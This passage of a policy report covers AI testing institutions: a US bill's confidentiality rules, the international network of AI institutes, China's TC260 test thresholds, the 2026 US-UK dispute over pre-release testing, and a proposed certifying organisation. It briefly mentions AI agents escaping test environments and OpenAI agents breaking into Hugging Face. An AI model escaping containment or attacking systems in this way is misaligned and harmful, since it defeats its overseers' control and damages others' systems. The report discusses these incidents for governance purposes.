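Obernolte proposed raising the amount to $100 million but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know what the centre would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it. People who disagree about much else want a statute for the centre, for different reasons. The America First Policy Institute, which is close to Trump, fears that a future administration would give the centre diversity work, and Khanna objects to how the present administration runs it.

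The bill would make the centre harder to close and would help with hiring, since 15 better-paid experts would equal at least half its present staff. An annual report to Congress would have to cover the centre's budget and any staffing gaps. But the law would not have prevented the two main problems of 2026, the commerce secretary's dismissal of Burns after four days and the administration's decision to keep the test results private.

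The confidentiality rules could do more harm. The centre could not publish a company's information without its consent, and no federal, state or local government in America could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. This would encourage companies to be frank. But if a developer told the centre that its new model had escaped from a test environment, a regulator that wanted to stop the model would have to find the evidence elsewhere.

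The SAFE AI Act, by contrast, would give the same centre the power to limit how fast a company's models improve. If Congress passed both bills, it would have to decide which rule applied to information companies handed over. A better confidentiality rule would protect trade secrets and honest mistakes but let the centre pass evidence of serious danger to whoever can stop the model.

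## How national bodies work together

An American company can release a model to British hospitals and Australian insurers on the same day, so governments have good reason to share what they know about it. They could cooperate on four tasks, and have made much more progress on the first two.

| Task | Main body today | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing science | The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Summarise research for every government | Test models or demand company records |
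| Agreeing test methods | The international network of AI institutes | Run joint tests and publish the methods | Make anyone use them |
| Recognising one another's results | None for frontier models | Governments share some results informally | Make one country accept another's test |
| Verifying that states keep an agreement | None for AI | – | There is no binding limit on frontier models to verify |

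### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its forty experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, so they don't speak for their governments. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel must summarize the evidence each year to inform policy, without recommending particular policies.

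AI changes a lot between the panel's yearly reports, but the panel can also write short briefs. It published its brief on OpenAI's runaway agents about ten weeks after the agents broke into Hugging Face, which is fast for the UN but too slow to warn anyone during an incident. The panel is more useful for settling which risks are real, because a government that distrusts American or Chinese testers may still believe a group that includes experts from both countries.

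### The network of AI institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI coordinates it.

In 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test, on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They tested its academic knowledge, its use of several languages, and whether it made things up when answering from a document. The main purpose was to compare how the institutes worked.

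Singapore led the second test in early 2025. The institutes put more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, including Telugu and Kiswahili, and looked for five kinds of harmful answer. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI models that graded the answers both varied between languages. Unreliable grading is a serious problem for an institute with nobody who speaks the language. A third exercise, in July 2025, tested whether AI agents would leak private information, commit fraud or carry out cyberattacks. It again focused more on methods than on scores.

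These exercises are worthwhile because British and Japanese results are hard to compare if the testers allowed different numbers of attempts. But they provide little information about the newest frontier models, and membership does not give an institute the right to test one. The published lists of participants for the second and third exercises also do not include the United States, where most of those models come from.

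The American and British institutes have achieved more as a pair. In September 2025 NIST reported that their joint work had led OpenAI and Anthropic to make security improvements. The two institutes tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 together in July 2026. Two months later, the White House tried to give the British the lowest priority.

### China's institutions

China was not a founding member of the network. Its closest equivalent to an evaluation institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which universities, state research bodies and laboratories formed in early 2025. It represents Chinese researchers internationally, but it is a loose group with no regulatory power.

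In China, the power to act belongs to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. This comes close to licensing public chatbots, an idea the United States is still debating.

A national standards committee, TC260, writes the tests. Its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024) sets measurable thresholds, unlike most of the European drafts:

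- The company keeps at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks.
- Testers draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set that it ought to answer.

The last rule catches models that refuse everything. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

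Countries can agree on how to sample and score a model's answers while disagreeing about which answers are dangerous. An engineer in London could use the test's method, but the British government would not want some of its questions. The first group of risks concerns violations of "core socialist values", which include content that undermines state power. Passing the test also shows almost nothing about whether the model can break into a company network.

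China and the United States are closer on severe risks. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) warns that humans could lose control of AI and that AI could help people make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, although the framework is guidance and carries no penalties. Joint work on those risks would be the most useful place to start, and the two countries could do it in the international AI standards committee that produced ISO/IEC 42001, where both are already members.

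### The American request to test first

In June 2026, ten days after the president's order on frontier models, the US government barred Anthropic from giving its latest models to any foreign national. Officials cited national security and disagreed with the company about a possible way round a model's safeguards, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI. Anthropic suspended access for all customers because it was so awkward to block only foreign nationals.

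On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the request a day later. A senior American official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

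Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. Kelly (2026) reported on 9 September that the company had never before left the institute out of its pre-release tests (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Anthropic said that only certain American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the government to widen access. It is less clear what OpenAI did, because the company declined to comment.

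The White House reversed its position within three weeks. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that Britain had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Butcher calls the White House's original request an order, while most other reports describe it as a request. Anthropic may have seen little difference between the two after what happened in June.

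Narayan confirmed the news the next day but was cautious about how long the arrangement would last. He said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

The tests that followed are better evidence than the announcements. UK AISI had an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra by 10 November, so it certainly had access to OpenAI's models by then. Access to Anthropic's models has probably resumed too, since Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 has a section on testing by UK AISI (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). The results AISI published in December cover only OpenAI's models, but it expects to test other companies' models.

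The American concern was reasonable. If a new model can find flaws in hardened networks, a government will want to repair its own networks before more people can use the model. Each additional organisation with access also gives spies another place to steal it from. But UK AISI needed only four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra, and the American and British testers could have worked at the same time while the company delayed the release. Making the British wait also kept new models from a team that is much larger than CAISI's and publishes more of its findings.

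Britain had little to bargain with because UK AISI depends on voluntary agreements. In theory, the EU is in a stronger position because its AI Office doesn't need the companies' consent. But it would still have to decide whether to fine an American company for doing what the White House had asked.

### Accepting another country's results

If five governments each required their own 30-day test of a model, one after another, the tests would take five months. At the pace METR measured, AI models' time horizon would grow about 2.6-fold in that time. If the governments ran their tests in parallel, or all accepted a single test, testing would take one month and the time horizon would grow about 1.2-fold.

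Governments accept one another's test results in other fields. About thirty countries recognise one another's security certificates for products such as firewalls, under an arrangement called the Common Criteria. Since 2014 it has mostly been limited to the less demanding levels of testing. Governments still want to check the most sensitive products themselves.

National bodies would probably be cautious about relying on each other's tests of frontier models. To rely on an American result, Britain would need to know which version the Americans tested, which safeguards were on and how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities. Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026) reported in August that the American framework's metrics and reporting requirements were undisclosed. Each institute could start modestly by publishing its test conditions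 in a common format and letting a partner repeat a few runs.

### An organisation that certifies countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would check whether each country's laws and regulators met agreed minimum standards. It would certify the countries that did, and each country would regulate its own companies. To enforce the standards, members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and might also stop exporting advanced chips to those countries.

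A country that wants to join would go through these steps:

1. It passes the required laws and sets up a regulator. A poor country could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies for it.
2. The IAIO checks the system and certifies the country. Foreign inspectors don't need to enter its AI laboratories, so it can protect commercial secrets more easily.
3. Its companies can sell freely to other members and buy their chips.
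4. It bans AI products from uncertified countries. In the stronger version of the proposal, it loses its certificate if it doesn't.

A country that stays out avoids the cost of the rules, and its developers can release models sooner. But those developers lose customers in every member country and may have trouble getting chips. Some will probably move to a member country.

How attractive it is for a country to join depends on which countries have already joined. Suppose a country earns $10 billion a year by exporting AI and products that use it, and can't easily sell them elsewhere.

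| Members' share of its export market | Yearly loss if it stays out | If the rules cost $1 billion a year | If the rules cost $4 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.5 billion | Stays out | Stays out |
| 20% | $2 billion | Joins | Stays out |
| 60% | $6 billion | Joins | Joins |

The first few members therefore have to join for other reasons, such as fear of an accident. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group might have to start the scheme and expand it.

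The fourth step addresses a familiar weakness of sanctions, which is that each country would rather leave enforcement to others. A member would prefer not to ban uncertified imports if the ban costs it $200 million a year in higher prices. But if it loses its certificate for failing to enforce the ban, and other members buy 20 per cent of its exports, worth $2 billion, it would give up $2 billion to save $200 million. Trager and colleagues point out that states, which normally have to act together to enforce rules, would then have to act together to avoid enforcing them.

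The calculation works best for a medium-sized country and is harder to apply to the United States and China. China exports more than $3 trillion worth of goods a year, and almost any factory may now use AI, so if China stayed out, members would have to decide whether to block those goods. If the United States stayed out, members would be refusing the best models. In both cases they would be tempted to weaken the rules, and the large countries would know it. A narrow ban on AI services would be more credible than a ban on every product made with the help of AI.

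Enforcement at the border would also be difficult. A customs officer can't tell which model helped to design a car, and anyone can download an open-weight model without going through customs. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so a government could put its riskiest project under military control. Many countries would also need new laws before they could qualify, because little of the middle powers' AI policy is binding.

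Trager and colleagues, two of whom worked for Microsoft, hoped governments could agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a summit, but three years later the organisation doesn't exist.

### Aviation, nuclear material and banking

The IAIO borrows mainly from aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. People also often cite the nuclear inspectorate as a model for AI, and bank supervision is another useful comparison.

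| | Civil aviation | Nuclear inspection | Bank supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| International body | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Basel Committee |
| What it inspects | How well each country oversees its airlines and aircraft | Nuclear material and the sites that hold it | Whether each country's rules match the agreed ones |
| Who enforces | Other countries, by restricting flights | The UN Security Council, after a referral | National supervisors |
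| Where the likeness to AI ends | An aircraft has to land in the country that wants to ban it | Nobody can copy plutonium | Banks publish accounts in a common form |

Aviation shows that a scheme that certifies countries can work. In 2015 ICAO found serious weaknesses in Thailand's safety oversight. ICAO can't ground airlines, but Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the United States downgraded the country's rating. Thailand reformed its regulator. ICAO removed its warning in 2017, but the United States did not restore the rating until 2025. A similar scheme for AI would have less leverage, because people may still be able to download a model that their country has banned.

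IAEA inspectors count and measure nuclear material, and leave cameras and seals behind. They have a clear quantity to look for, because the agency assumes that a country could make a bomb from about eight kilograms of plutonium. AI chips are somewhat similar, because they are physical objects that only a few factories can make. Model weights are different because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place.

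The IAEA concentrates its inspections on countries without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors, and all five can veto action by the Security Council. An AI inspectorate would most need access in the United States and China, which both have that veto.

The Basel Committee's standards have no legal force. In 2014 the Committee judged the EU's rules on bank capital "materially non-compliant", and nobody punished the EU. Such a review can embarrass a government, but a powerful member can tolerate the embarrassment.

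The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, has more influence because investors react to its lists of deficient countries. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimated that a listing reduced a country's foreign capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. This supports the idea behind the IAIO, at least for countries that need foreign money, but it is weaker evidence about a country that has the world's best models and can choose its customers.

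### Agreements between rivals

Many people doubt that the United States and China would ever accept binding limits on AI. Each would fear that the other was cheating, and a lead of a few months could bring a large military advantage. Their governments also disagree about what international bodies are for. The United States told the Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected centralised international control of AI, while China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai.

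Even allies disagree about AI safety standards. Butcher reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue common standards, whereas Trump thinks American developers should largely police themselves. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes the October reversal as a sign of a softer American attitude to international safety work, and notes that Trump's task force had just told developers to report security incidents. But Britain and the United States trust each other far more than either trusts China, and restoring access for a few testers still took weeks of lobbying.

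Rival countries have agreed to inspect each other's weapons before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles. They eliminated 2,692 of them by 1991, and each side stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. Under New START, a later treaty between the United States and Russia, each country could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. An AI inspector would similarly have to confirm what a data centre was doing without seeing the model's weights.

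The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer parallel for AI in one respect, because its inspectors visit private companies, including commercial chemical plants in the United States and China. Neither country, then, objects in principle to foreign inspectors on industrial sites. By contrast, the treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after signing it.

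These examples show that rivals sometimes accept inspection, but they don't show that AI would be as easy to inspect. Satellites can often find missile bases. They can also find big data centres, but their images don't show whether a centre is training a dangerous model or serving customers. Inspection can also fail because a country breaks an agreement or stops taking part. Syria used chemical weapons after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023, three years before the treaty expired.

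Time may be the bigger obstacle. The talks on the 1987 treaty began in 1981 and included a Soviet walkout of more than a year. At the current pace, AI's time horizon would double twenty times in six years. New START took only about a year, but its negotiators could build on decades of earlier treaties and inspections.

Rivals can reach smaller agreements sooner. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1971 they promised to tell each other about certain nuclear accidents. Neither agreement needed inspectors, because both sides gained from keeping it. The United States and China could similarly promise to tell each other when an AI agent escapes and attacks computers in the other country. This would not limit anyone's research, and it might stop one government from mistaking a company's accident for a deliberate attack.
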